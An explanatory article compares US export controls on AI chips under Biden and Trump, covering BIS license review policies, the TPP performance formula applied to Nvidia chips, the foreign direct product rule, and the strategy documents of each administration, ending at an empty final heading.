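# US AI chip controls under Biden and Trump: what stayed the same and what changed

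## How do US controls on AI chips work?

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules that require companies to get government permission before sending the most powerful AI processors to certain countries and buyers. China is the main target. The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022, and since January 2025 the Trump administration has kept some of them, loosened others and added new ones. Biden officials described their goal as AI leadership, by which they meant leading the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Trump officials say they want AI dominance, with the US superior in the field and the rest of the world using American technology.

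US chip controls reflect two competing views of their purpose. One is denial, which means keeping advanced computing power from a rival no matter how many sales American companies lose. The other is the market-share argument, that selling chips to a rival keeps it dependent on American technology and deprives its own chipmakers of customers. To tell which view a rule serves, readers need to know how the government measures a chip, which buyers need a license, and how officials decide on an application.

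### Why computing power matters

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model by repeating simple multiplications and additions an enormous number of times. One part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden rule of January 2025 that the government never enforced, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Cleary. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a single H100 at full speed would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. A hundred thousand H100s would need about twelve days at full speed, and a good deal longer in practice, because real training runs reach only part of a chip's rated speed. Running a finished model also takes chips. Chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, so governments can control them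 far more easily than algorithms or data.

The official case for the controls is mainly military, and it hardly differs between the two administrations. *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, a Biden-era press release from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, linked advanced chips to new weapons systems, faster and more accurate military decisions, electronic warfare and the surveillance of citizens. The bureau's November 2026 rule under Trump, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, has a similar list: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation.

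### BIS and its licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it keep a list of controlled items and require licenses for them. The law also exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and hear comments before a rule takes effect, so chip rules can change very quickly under either party. In its revision of the first controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS argued that delaying them by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and acquire chipmaking equipment.

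A license is the government's permission for a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid. The requirement covers shipments out of the United States, reexports (such as when a distributor in one foreign country sends American chips to another), and transfers between parties within one foreign country. BIS has created license exceptions for some less sensitive sales, which let exporters proceed without a license if they meet set conditions. Under one of the exceptions from 2023, the exporter must notify BIS before shipping certain weaker chips to China, and BIS and its partner agencies then have 25 days to object.

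When a sale needs a license, the outcome depends largely on the review policy that BIS has announced for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. The third policy is a presumption of approval, which the 2023 rule applied to most sales outside the embargoed countries. All three policies still require a license, so BIS can open or close a market by switching between them, without changing the list of controlled chips.

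In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency estimated that it would receive 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the starting point. Case-by-case review does not guarantee any number of approvals, and officials can still deny every application or attach conditions that the buyer will not accept.

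Outsiders often cannot tell which of these happened because most individual licensing decisions are not public, even though the rules are. BIS told companies that had asked for fuller licensing statistics that the law requires it to withhold certain information about applications unless release is in the national interest, with an exception for some congressional committees. Evidence about what the government licensed tends to come from company filings, testimony and the press.

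### How BIS measures a chip

To decide which chips need a license, BIS has since October 2023 used a score called total processing performance, or TPP. It is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. In the rule's own terms:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic arithmetic of AI. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the chip's data sheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied.

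The score multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Without the bit length, the score would depend on the manufacturer's choice of precision. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers will typically perform about 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both results give a score of 4,800. If the scores differ between precisions, the highest counts.

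The headline speeds in Nvidia's data sheets often assume "sparse" data, which lets the chip skip some of the zeros and doubles its apparent speed. The rule counts only dense calculations, in which the chip skips nothing, so the table applies the formula to the dense 8-bit speeds in the published specifications of four Nvidia chips. The H20, H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, and the B200 to the newer Blackwell generation. The H100 and H200 figures are for the standard server module.

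| Chip | Trillion operations per second (8-bit, dense) | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | about half |
| H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 7.5 times |

The B200 can also work with 4-bit numbers, at about 9,000 trillion operations a second, and 9,000 × 4 again makes 36,000.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class. The H100, H200 and B200 are all far above that threshold. BIS had foreseen that buyers could use larger numbers of weaker chips instead, so it added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is also in the top class if its density is at least 5.92. A lower class covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least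 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and, on Hopper's silicon area of 814 square millimeters, a density of about 2.9. It therefore misses the lower class by 32 points of TPP on the first test and by about 0.3 in density on the second. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes the H20 as a chip that Nvidia designed to meet the US limits, and these narrow margins support that description.

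TPP does not measure how fast a chip can move data to and from memory. When a model answers a user's question, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's numbers from memory, and a faster processor does little to shorten the wait. The H20's published memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. TPP is therefore a better guide to how well a chip can train models than to how well it can run them. BIS has partly addressed this gap. In December 2024 it began controlling high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI processors, as a separate product. The January 2026 rule limits case-by-case review to chips below both a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, but the B200 has a TPP of 36,000, well over the first.

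### Which buyers and which chips the rules reach

BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important for AI chips is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. The State Department keeps the underlying embargo list. Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* gives Afghanistan, China, Iraq, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela as examples. Hong Kong counts as part of China for these purposes, but the chip rules name Macau separately, so they often refer to "Country Group D:5 or Macau". Membership can change with diplomacy. According to Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia*, Cambodia left the group on February 3, 2026, about three months after the White House announced the policy change.

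Under the headquarters test, BIS treats a company according to where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, wherever the chips go. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs a license just as its parent would. Otherwise, Chinese companies could easily get around the controls by having chips delivered to subsidiaries abroad. The test took effect with the October 2023 rule on November 17, 2023, and is still in force. The Trump administration confirmed this in May 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), after exporters asked whether the test still applied given the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

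The test applies to the company that receives the chips. For three years, it did not address remote access, in which a Chinese company rents time on chips in someone else's data center. The November 2026 rule covers this practice.

US controls can also apply to chips made abroad. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and a chip can go from Taiwan to a customer in Asia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US control to goods made abroad with US technology. According to Cleary, an item must meet two conditions for the rule to apply. It must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself such a product. The exporter must also know, or have reason to know, that the item is going somewhere the rule covers.

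Advanced chips nearly always meet the first condition because American tools are so common in chip factories. In December 2024 BIS advised companies to presume that any integrated circuit came from a plant with at least one qualifying US tool. The second condition at first centered on China but has grown over time. In October 2023 BIS widened it to D:5 and two other groups of countries that the agency watches for security reasons, minus some close partners, and in January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule made it worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide reach while repealing most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule. This reach puts foreign-made chips under the same regulations as American-made ones, but whether a given sale needs a license still depends on the chip, the country and the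 buyer.

### The main dates

Before there were any AI chip rules, the first Trump administration's 2019 and 2020 measures against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei used the foreign direct product rule to cut it off from chips made abroad. The first controls on AI chips followed in October 2022. BIS rewrote them around TPP in October 2023 and extended them to memory and more chipmaking tools in December 2024. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The H200 rule dates from January 2026, and the rule on remote access from November 2026.

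### Why recent texts say "SI"

The November 2026 rule refers to AI chips as "advanced SI semiconductors" and to AI models as "SI models". On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines SI as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. This is much more ordinary than what the technology industry usually means by superintelligence, which is a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

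The new name therefore did not change which chips need a license. The order exempts older rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so the regulations now contain both terms, sometimes in the same document. The November 2026 rule, for example, explains the switch to SI in its first footnote, but it still uses the AI Diffusion Rule's old name and refers technical questions to the director of BIS's "AI, Computers, and Telecommunications Division".

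## What did the Biden administration mean by AI leadership?

President Biden gave his fullest account of AI leadership three months before he left office, in NSM-25, an October 24, 2024 memorandum to his cabinet and the heads of the intelligence agencies. It deals mostly with how the United States should build and use AI, and its public text does not mention export controls. The administration gave its reasons for denying chips to China in two speeches by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, and in the preambles to three BIS rules. The Trump administration has since replaced NSM-25 with its own memorandum, NSPM-11.

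### The aims of NSM-25

In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden set three objectives. The United States would lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Its national security agencies would use powerful AI, with safeguards for civil liberties, privacy and safety. And it would work with allies on an international framework for governing the technology. Biden added that success would depend on effective global norms as well as superior technology. Sullivan made both points at one of the administration's last press briefings, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*. Asked to name the greatest threat to national security, he named AI rather than China or Russia, and said, "We have to stay ahead, and we have to shape the rules."

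The administration treated safety as part of AI leadership and argued that it would help the United States compete. Biden directed the AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (general-purpose systems close to the best available) before their release. On the day of the memorandum, Sullivan (2024) argued in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* that the United States could not lead the world if people did not trust its systems. He compared AI safeguards to early railroad safety standards, which allowed trains to run faster.

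Biden wanted a lead in AI because he thought it would produce military and intelligence applications, bring economic growth and guard against strategic surprise, in which a rival suddenly gains an ability that nobody had prepared for. It would also help like-minded countries limit the misuse of AI and the spread of digital authoritarianism. But he warned that competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon put resources into research that American developers could not match without government support. He named no competitor, but *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies China as by far the strongest.

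### Chips, data centers and the missing export controls

In section 3.1 of the memorandum, Biden wrote that current AI development depends heavily on computing power. To keep its lead, the United States had to keep developing the most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced data centers. Most of his instructions were domestic. He asked the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for data centers and for the power plants, transmission lines and fiber cables that serve them. The Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies had to consider large-scale AI when they planned computing facilities. The National Science Foundation had to share computing resources with universities and other researchers who would otherwise lack them. One instruction extended abroad. It required several departments to use their existing powers to encourage investment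 in strategic AI technologies, foreign as well as American.

In Section 3.2, on foreign intelligence, Biden gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them. He also asked CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to proprietary information about training methods or hardware. These measures guard American technology against theft, sabotage and takeovers, but they don't stop an American company from selling a finished chip to a Chinese customer.

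A reporter raised export controls in a briefing the evening before the memorandum's release. According to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024), an unnamed senior official replied that the memorandum did emphasize them "at a high level", including the need to keep adapting to evasion. The public text, however, has only general language about guarding American AI from foreign actors, with no commitment to maintain chip controls and no instruction to revise them. It explains why the administration wanted a lead in computing power, but does not mention that it was denying chips to anyone to keep one. The official may have been thinking of the memorandum's classified annex, which another official on the call described as mainly about adversary threats.

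### The case for denial

Sullivan had already made that case in September 2022, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the United States had based its export controls on a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

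Under a sliding scale, the best chip that China may buy improves along with American chips, so the gap between them stays about the same. The gap widens every year if the limit is fixed while American chips improve. BIS set fixed numerical limits, although it promised to review them.

Sullivan also said that American and allied restrictions had forced Russia's military to use chips from dishwashers. He concluded that export controls could harm an adversary and weaken its forces over time, as well as deny it technology. He did not say that he would use them this way against China. Three weeks after the speech, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first controls on AI chips, and in 2023 it cited his remarks as an example of the administration previewing its policy.

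The official reasons for denying China advanced chips were military use, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was already using advanced chips and supercomputers for all three, including to design and test nuclear weapons and missiles. In 2015 the bureau had restricted four Chinese organizations over supercomputers it believed were contributing to nuclear explosive work. The 2023 preamble added unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition and guidance for hypersonic weapons. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) also listed AI that could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction or support powerful cyberattacks.

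Over these two years the emphasis moved from supercomputers toward frontier AI. CSIS argues that some allies found the military justification of 2022 incomplete, because the controls reversed 25 years of American trade and technology policy toward China. In its view, the larger reason was the strategic importance of frontier AI systems, which officials mostly left unstated in public until NSM-25. This reading fits the 2022 rule, which came out nearly two months before ChatGPT, better than it fits the 2023 rule. A year before NSM-25, the Bureau of Industry and Security openly justified wider controls by the need to cover chips that could train frontier models, though it still described the danger in terms of warfare.

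### From computing power to a lead

Biden officials stated each part of the argument for denying access to chips, but no single document from the period sets out the whole argument. Its premise is that computing power drives AI capability. Sullivan said in 2024 that developing advanced AI takes large volumes of advanced chips. By this reasoning, a country with fewer of them would probably build weaker models, or build the same models later.

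The next premise is that the United States and its allies control the supply of leading chips. American companies design these chips, and the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to those made in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its 2022 controls, particularly those on listed products, focused on "key gateway items" that Chinese organizations needed and China did not make.

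These premises would justify refusing chips to the Chinese military. To justify refusing them to the whole country, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove the barriers separating civilian research and business from the defense sector. In 2023, BIS said the policy makes it much harder for exporters and officials to identify sales that will serve only civilian purposes. The army might end up using a chip sold to an internet company, and U.S. officials could not be sure of finding out. The controls therefore had to cover every buyer in China. If none of them can buy the best chips, and China cannot make its own, Chinese developers will have less computing power and the United States will keep its lead.

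The premise about supply is the most vulnerable, because denying China chips works only while China cannot make comparable ones, and it gives China another reason to try. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in 2023 that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gaps in the market. In December 2024, BIS wrote that China was responding to the controls on chipmaking equipment with research funding, new facilities and support for domestic toolmakers, and BIS tightened its controls on equipment and memory in response. It also wrote that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. If that is right, China would have pursued its own chips even if it could buy American ones freely, though the controls may well have made the effort more urgent.

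How much a lead in computing matters also depends on how AI develops. Sullivan said some experts expected exponential gains within the decade, while others expected a plateau, after which applying existing systems would matter most. A lead in training chips matters much more in the first case. Sullivan did not choose between these forecasts and said the government had to be ready for the whole range.

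Alongside export controls, the Biden administration's policy included the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided about $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the most effective approach combined restrictions on China with support for American and allied technology.

### Commercial reasoning under Biden

The Biden administration blocked exports of only the more powerful chips, and officials cited trade and American competitiveness to explain why they did not go further. Some of this reasoning came from the Export Control Reform Act, under which the government is to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the economy, and to keep checking that they do not damage American leadership in technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security accordingly described its approach as "calibrated" and said it focused on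 key cutting-edge technologies to avoid undercutting that leadership or interfering unduly with trade.

With each round of controls, the Biden administration gave assurances that it was trying to limit the harm to trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the first controls "targeted" in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), and added a temporary license that let some manufacturing continue in China for customers elsewhere. A year later, in BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised to minimize any unintended effect on trade. In December 2024, BIS wrote that it had designed the controls to avoid significant harm to global commercial supply chains.

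BIS put this into practice in October 2023 by setting thresholds that left weaker chips outside both controlled classes. It also exempted chips with a TPP under 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centers, including most consumer graphics cards. Nvidia sold its H20, which fell just below the lower class, in China without a license for the rest of Biden's term.

At a defense forum in California on December 2, 2023, Raimondo told chip executives that she knew they were "a little cranky" about losing revenue, but "such is life," because national security mattered more in the short term than their revenue did (Martin, 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). Nvidia had designed chips for China to fit under the 2022 limits, and after BIS restricted those in 2023, the company designed three more. Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way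 that let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day".

Nine days later she sounded more open to chip sales. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia in talks with Biden administration about AI chip sales to China*, she told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should" sell AI chips to China, because most of them would have commercial uses. Only the most powerful chips, which would allow China to train frontier models, were off limits.

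Her two statements are compatible if the government can tell which chips train frontier models. It had already failed to do this once. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training as the ones it had controlled. Her point about commercial uses is also hard to reconcile with the argument from military-civil fusion. If officials cannot tell which sales will stay civilian, they cannot tell for weaker chips either. The permitted chips differed from the forbidden ones in performance, but BIS had no better assurance about who would use them. BIS also did not act on her warning in the case of the H20, although Nvidia had designed that chip to fit the limits.

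In these speeches and rules, Biden officials still treated lost sales in China as a cost to keep small. They did not yet make the market-share argument, which holds that selling chips to China would make the United States safer by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology. They came much closer to it when they spoke about other countries. Sullivan said in 2024 that American companies were competing with Chinese firms such as Huawei to provide digital services around the world, and that he wanted the United States to be the technology partner of choice. He wanted to make countries an attractive offer before they committed to Chinese systems that would be expensive to abandon. He called this policy "protect and promote", and previewed the plan that became the AI Diffusion Rule.

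### Too strict or too loose?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 relevant public comments on the 2022 rule and replied to them in the preamble to its October 2023 rule. Several commenters thought the controls were too strict. One argued that American companies reinvest their revenue from China in research and development, which keeps them ahead of Chinese and other foreign competitors. BIS agreed that trade with China was important, but said that concerns about the effects of its controls could not deter it from protecting national security. It did not estimate how much research might be lost. BIS put national security first, but if less revenue means less research, the controls could also shrink the lead they are meant to protect.

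Another commenter doubted that denial would work, writing that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China and that China could probably develop better ones if it needed them, slowly and at significant cost. BIS conceded that certain Chinese weapons might not need the most advanced chips, but replied that hypersonic missiles do, as do the supercomputers that help design advanced weapons. It did not dispute the commenter's forecast and had little reason to, because a slower and more expensive Chinese effort benefits a government that wants to stay ahead. The forecast is therefore about as much an argument for the controls as against them.

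One commenter also objected on the basis of Sullivan's own standard, arguing that the United States would struggle to keep as large a lead as possible if it acted alone, alienated its allies and stopped its companies from selling consumer technology worldwide. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's similar worry that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS said it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage, and pointed to a provision it had narrowed in response to comments. It also promised regular reviews and said discussions with allies had shaped its revisions.

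Other commenters thought the controls were too loose. One warned that Chinese users could rent computing power from data centers in other countries, possibly including the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shared this concern but asked for more comments instead of writing a rule. Another commenter pointed to American investors who were helping China's chip industry obtain talent, intellectual property and equipment. BIS referred that commenter to a recent executive order on American investment abroad. Enforcement was another weak point. Martin reported that Commerce Secretary Raimondo told the forum in California that BIS had a budget of $200 million, about the cost of a few fighter jets, and asked Congress for more.

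## What does the Trump administration mean by AI dominance?

President Trump made AI dominance, meaning superior American AI that the rest of the world builds on, official policy on his fourth day in office. His administration has since explained it in a speech, an action plan, a national security strategy and a memorandum to the security agencies. Only the action plan discusses chip exports in any detail, and in it the White House supports denying advanced chips to adversaries. None of the five texts, including the original policy, contains the market-share argument.

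### The order of January 2025

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order uses "dominance" once, in a one-sentence policy statement that the United States would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order does not define the word, though "sustain" suggests Trump thought the country was already dominant. It uses "leadership" more often, including in the title and in a promise in the opening section to "retain global leadership".

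The order gave three of his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also had them review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on safe AI, and look for anything that stood in the way of the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind only the measures that conflicted with the new policy, and the phrase "as appropriate" left them some discretion. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) goes further than the order's wording when it describes this as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI models.

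The review had little bearing on the chip rules, because the order does not mention chips or exports and BIS had issued those rules under the Export Control Reform Act. NSM-25 was a more obvious target, because Biden had written it to meet a requirement of Order 14110, but Trump took another sixteen months to replace it.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to foreign governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR that the summit had started out as a forum on AI safety. Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. He also warned that excessive regulation could cripple the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described this warning as a rebuke to his hosts.

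The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four priorities from the speech. Vance wanted to make American AI the global "gold standard", avoid excessive regulation, remove ideological bias from AI, and see that workers benefit. The first depends on what people in other countries choose to use, and it later became a central aim of the action plan. In the passage reprinted in the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, Vance called the United States "the leader in AI" and said it had every part of the "full AI stack", the set of technologies that an AI product needs, from chips through models to applications.

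According to The American Bazaar, Vance accused some authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and promised to protect American AI and chip technology from theft. Like Biden's memorandum, his promise left open whether companies could sell finished chips to China.

### The race in the AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Three of Trump's advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios, his science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, his secretary of state and national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance", so they now treated dominance as something to win rather than sustain. They compared the contest to the space race and wanted the United States "and its allies" to win it.

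They also wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. By this measure, winning depends on how many people use a country's technology as well as on how good it is. The United States could have the best model and still lose if most developers elsewhere built on a rival's chips and software. Sullivan had wanted much the same under Biden, but Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio gave the aim much more weight by making it the test of who had won.

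The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argued that there had been a marked change from Biden, who relied heavily on restricting chip exports to protect America's lead, to Trump, who was actively promoting American AI abroad. That is a fair description of policy toward most of the world, but less so of policy toward China, where the plan's signatories wanted stricter enforcement.

The idea of the largest ecosystem could also support the market-share argument, because a Chinese developer who has to switch from Nvidia to Huawei chips starts writing software for a rival ecosystem instead of the American one. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio did not make that argument. They wanted to sell American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and to prevent adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation.

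### What the plan recommended on chips

The plan's chip provisions are in its third part, on international diplomacy and security, and start with exports to friendly countries. The White House wanted the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. The State Department, the Export-Import Bank and other agencies would then help close deals that met American security requirements. The plan argued that if the United States failed to meet foreign demand, its allies would turn to rivals and come to depend on them. This proposal led to the American AI Exports Program.

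A second set of recommendations was about finding out where chips end up. The Commerce Department and two White House offices would work with industry to "explore" location verification, which means using features of a chip to check that it is not in a forbidden country. One possible method is to time the chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known place. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the round trip over fiber takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. This can show that a chip is roughly where its owner claims, but not who is using it.

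*White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) noted that a bipartisan group of lawmakers was already hoping to pass a bill on the subject. The White House also wanted Commerce to work with intelligence officials to track diversion, and to inspect more foreign buyers in high-risk countries, especially where BIS had no export control officer.

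The White House's third recommendation was to add controls on the sub-systems inside chipmaking machines, which would have gone beyond Biden's controls. The United States and its allies restricted the major machines but left many of their sub-systems uncontrolled, so a Chinese toolmaker that could not buy a complete machine might still buy foreign parts and build its own. The new controls would support denial by making it harder for China to replace the chips it could not buy.

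Finally, the White House wanted allies to adopt American export controls and not to "backfill", or sell China what American companies may not. If allies did so anyway, it proposed responding with tools such as the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs, which penalize one country for its dealings with another. The White House also favored agreements among small groups of countries, rather than relying only on large treaty bodies. These allies are largely the countries it hoped to win as customers, and tariff threats could make American technology look like a riskier choice.

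The White House made its clearest case for denial in the plan's introduction to the recommendations on location and diversion. It wrote that advanced computing power supports both economic growth and new military capabilities, so denying "our foreign adversaries access to this resource" was a matter of geostrategic competition and national security. Biden officials could have written the same sentence, but the plan appeared only days after the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again.

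The plan's call to deny access to "advanced" computing power is compatible with the H20 sale if "advanced" is read narrowly. The White House did not define the word, set a TPP threshold or name any chip, and the H20 is weak for training. But the H20 runs finished models well, and a country needs to run models to get the economic or military benefits that the White House gave as its reason for denial. If "advanced" includes chips that run models well, the plan counts against the sale.

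Among early reactions to the plan, BusinessGhana's news report *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China* said the chip provisions lacked key details, and that they called for "creative approaches" to enforcement but made only two recommendations. Bloomberg Government's legal commentary *Trump’s AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* cautioned companies that the promise to cut red tape did not extend to export controls, and advised them to reassess their risks. Both points seem right, since the White House clearly wanted stricter enforcement but left open which chips it would enforce the rules against.

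### The National Security Strategy

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (November 2025) listed five core interests in the wider world, including that American technology and standards should "drive the world forward", particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The administration also wanted more research to preserve the country's advantage in military technologies, including AI, and more energy to power them.

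The same document rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" as an American goal, which seems at odds with the race for global dominance in AI that Trump's advisers had announced four months earlier. The White House may see no conflict, since "domination" can mean ruling over other countries and "dominance" having better technology. The strategy also refers to American dominance in energy and finance, which suggests that "dominance" is partly the administration's usual word for success and does not always imply a special theory of AI.

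The strategy offers allies more encouragement than the action plan does. The White House wrote that Trump's visits to Persian Gulf states in May 2025 had won their support for American AI, and that the United States should enlist European and Asian partners, including India, in a similar way. Countries that took on more of the defense of their own region and aligned their export controls with American ones could get better commercial terms, shared technology and help with defense purchases.

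In its strategy, the White House wanted trade with China to be "balanced and focused on non-sensitive factors", but it did not say whether AI chips are sensitive. The phrase supports denying sales if all AI chips are sensitive, but leaves room for some sales if only the best ones are. Within two months, BIS had moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review. The White House also hoped for a "mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing", backed by military deterrence. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, noted that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at a recent summit to suspend some export restrictions for a year. The strategy does not explain how officials should weigh a trade agreement against a chip control.

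### NSPM-11

On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers how the military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. Trump promised them "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries and organized the policy under four headings: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance that systems work reliably, and accountability.

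Many of the instructions have deadlines. Within 90 days, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) had to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and White House officials had to plan how the security agencies would get enough computing power, including high-security data centers. Within 120 days, agencies had to revise their purchasing to quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. They also had to partner with willing AI companies to protect the companies' technology, including from "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers.

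Trump also required agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, unless the agency grants a waiver. Agencies must also ensure that no supplier can disable or secretly alter a system the military depends on. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz connect these terms to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let its model be used for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

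The public text does not order any measures on chip exports. It mentions chips only in a definition, as one layer of the "AI technology stack", and Trump did not address it to the secretary of commerce, whose department controls exports. The most closely related provisions instruct the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, and the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain more on chip exports.

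Commentators disagreed about how far NSPM-11 departed from Biden's policy. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change", because both presidents wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the assurances about rights as lip service. Klare thought the memorandum was more cautious than Trump's own policies of 2025. He pointed out that three days before issuing it, Trump had signed an order letting developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release. Biden's memorandum had also provided for voluntary tests, so on this point Trump had moved back toward Biden's policy.

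### The texts compared

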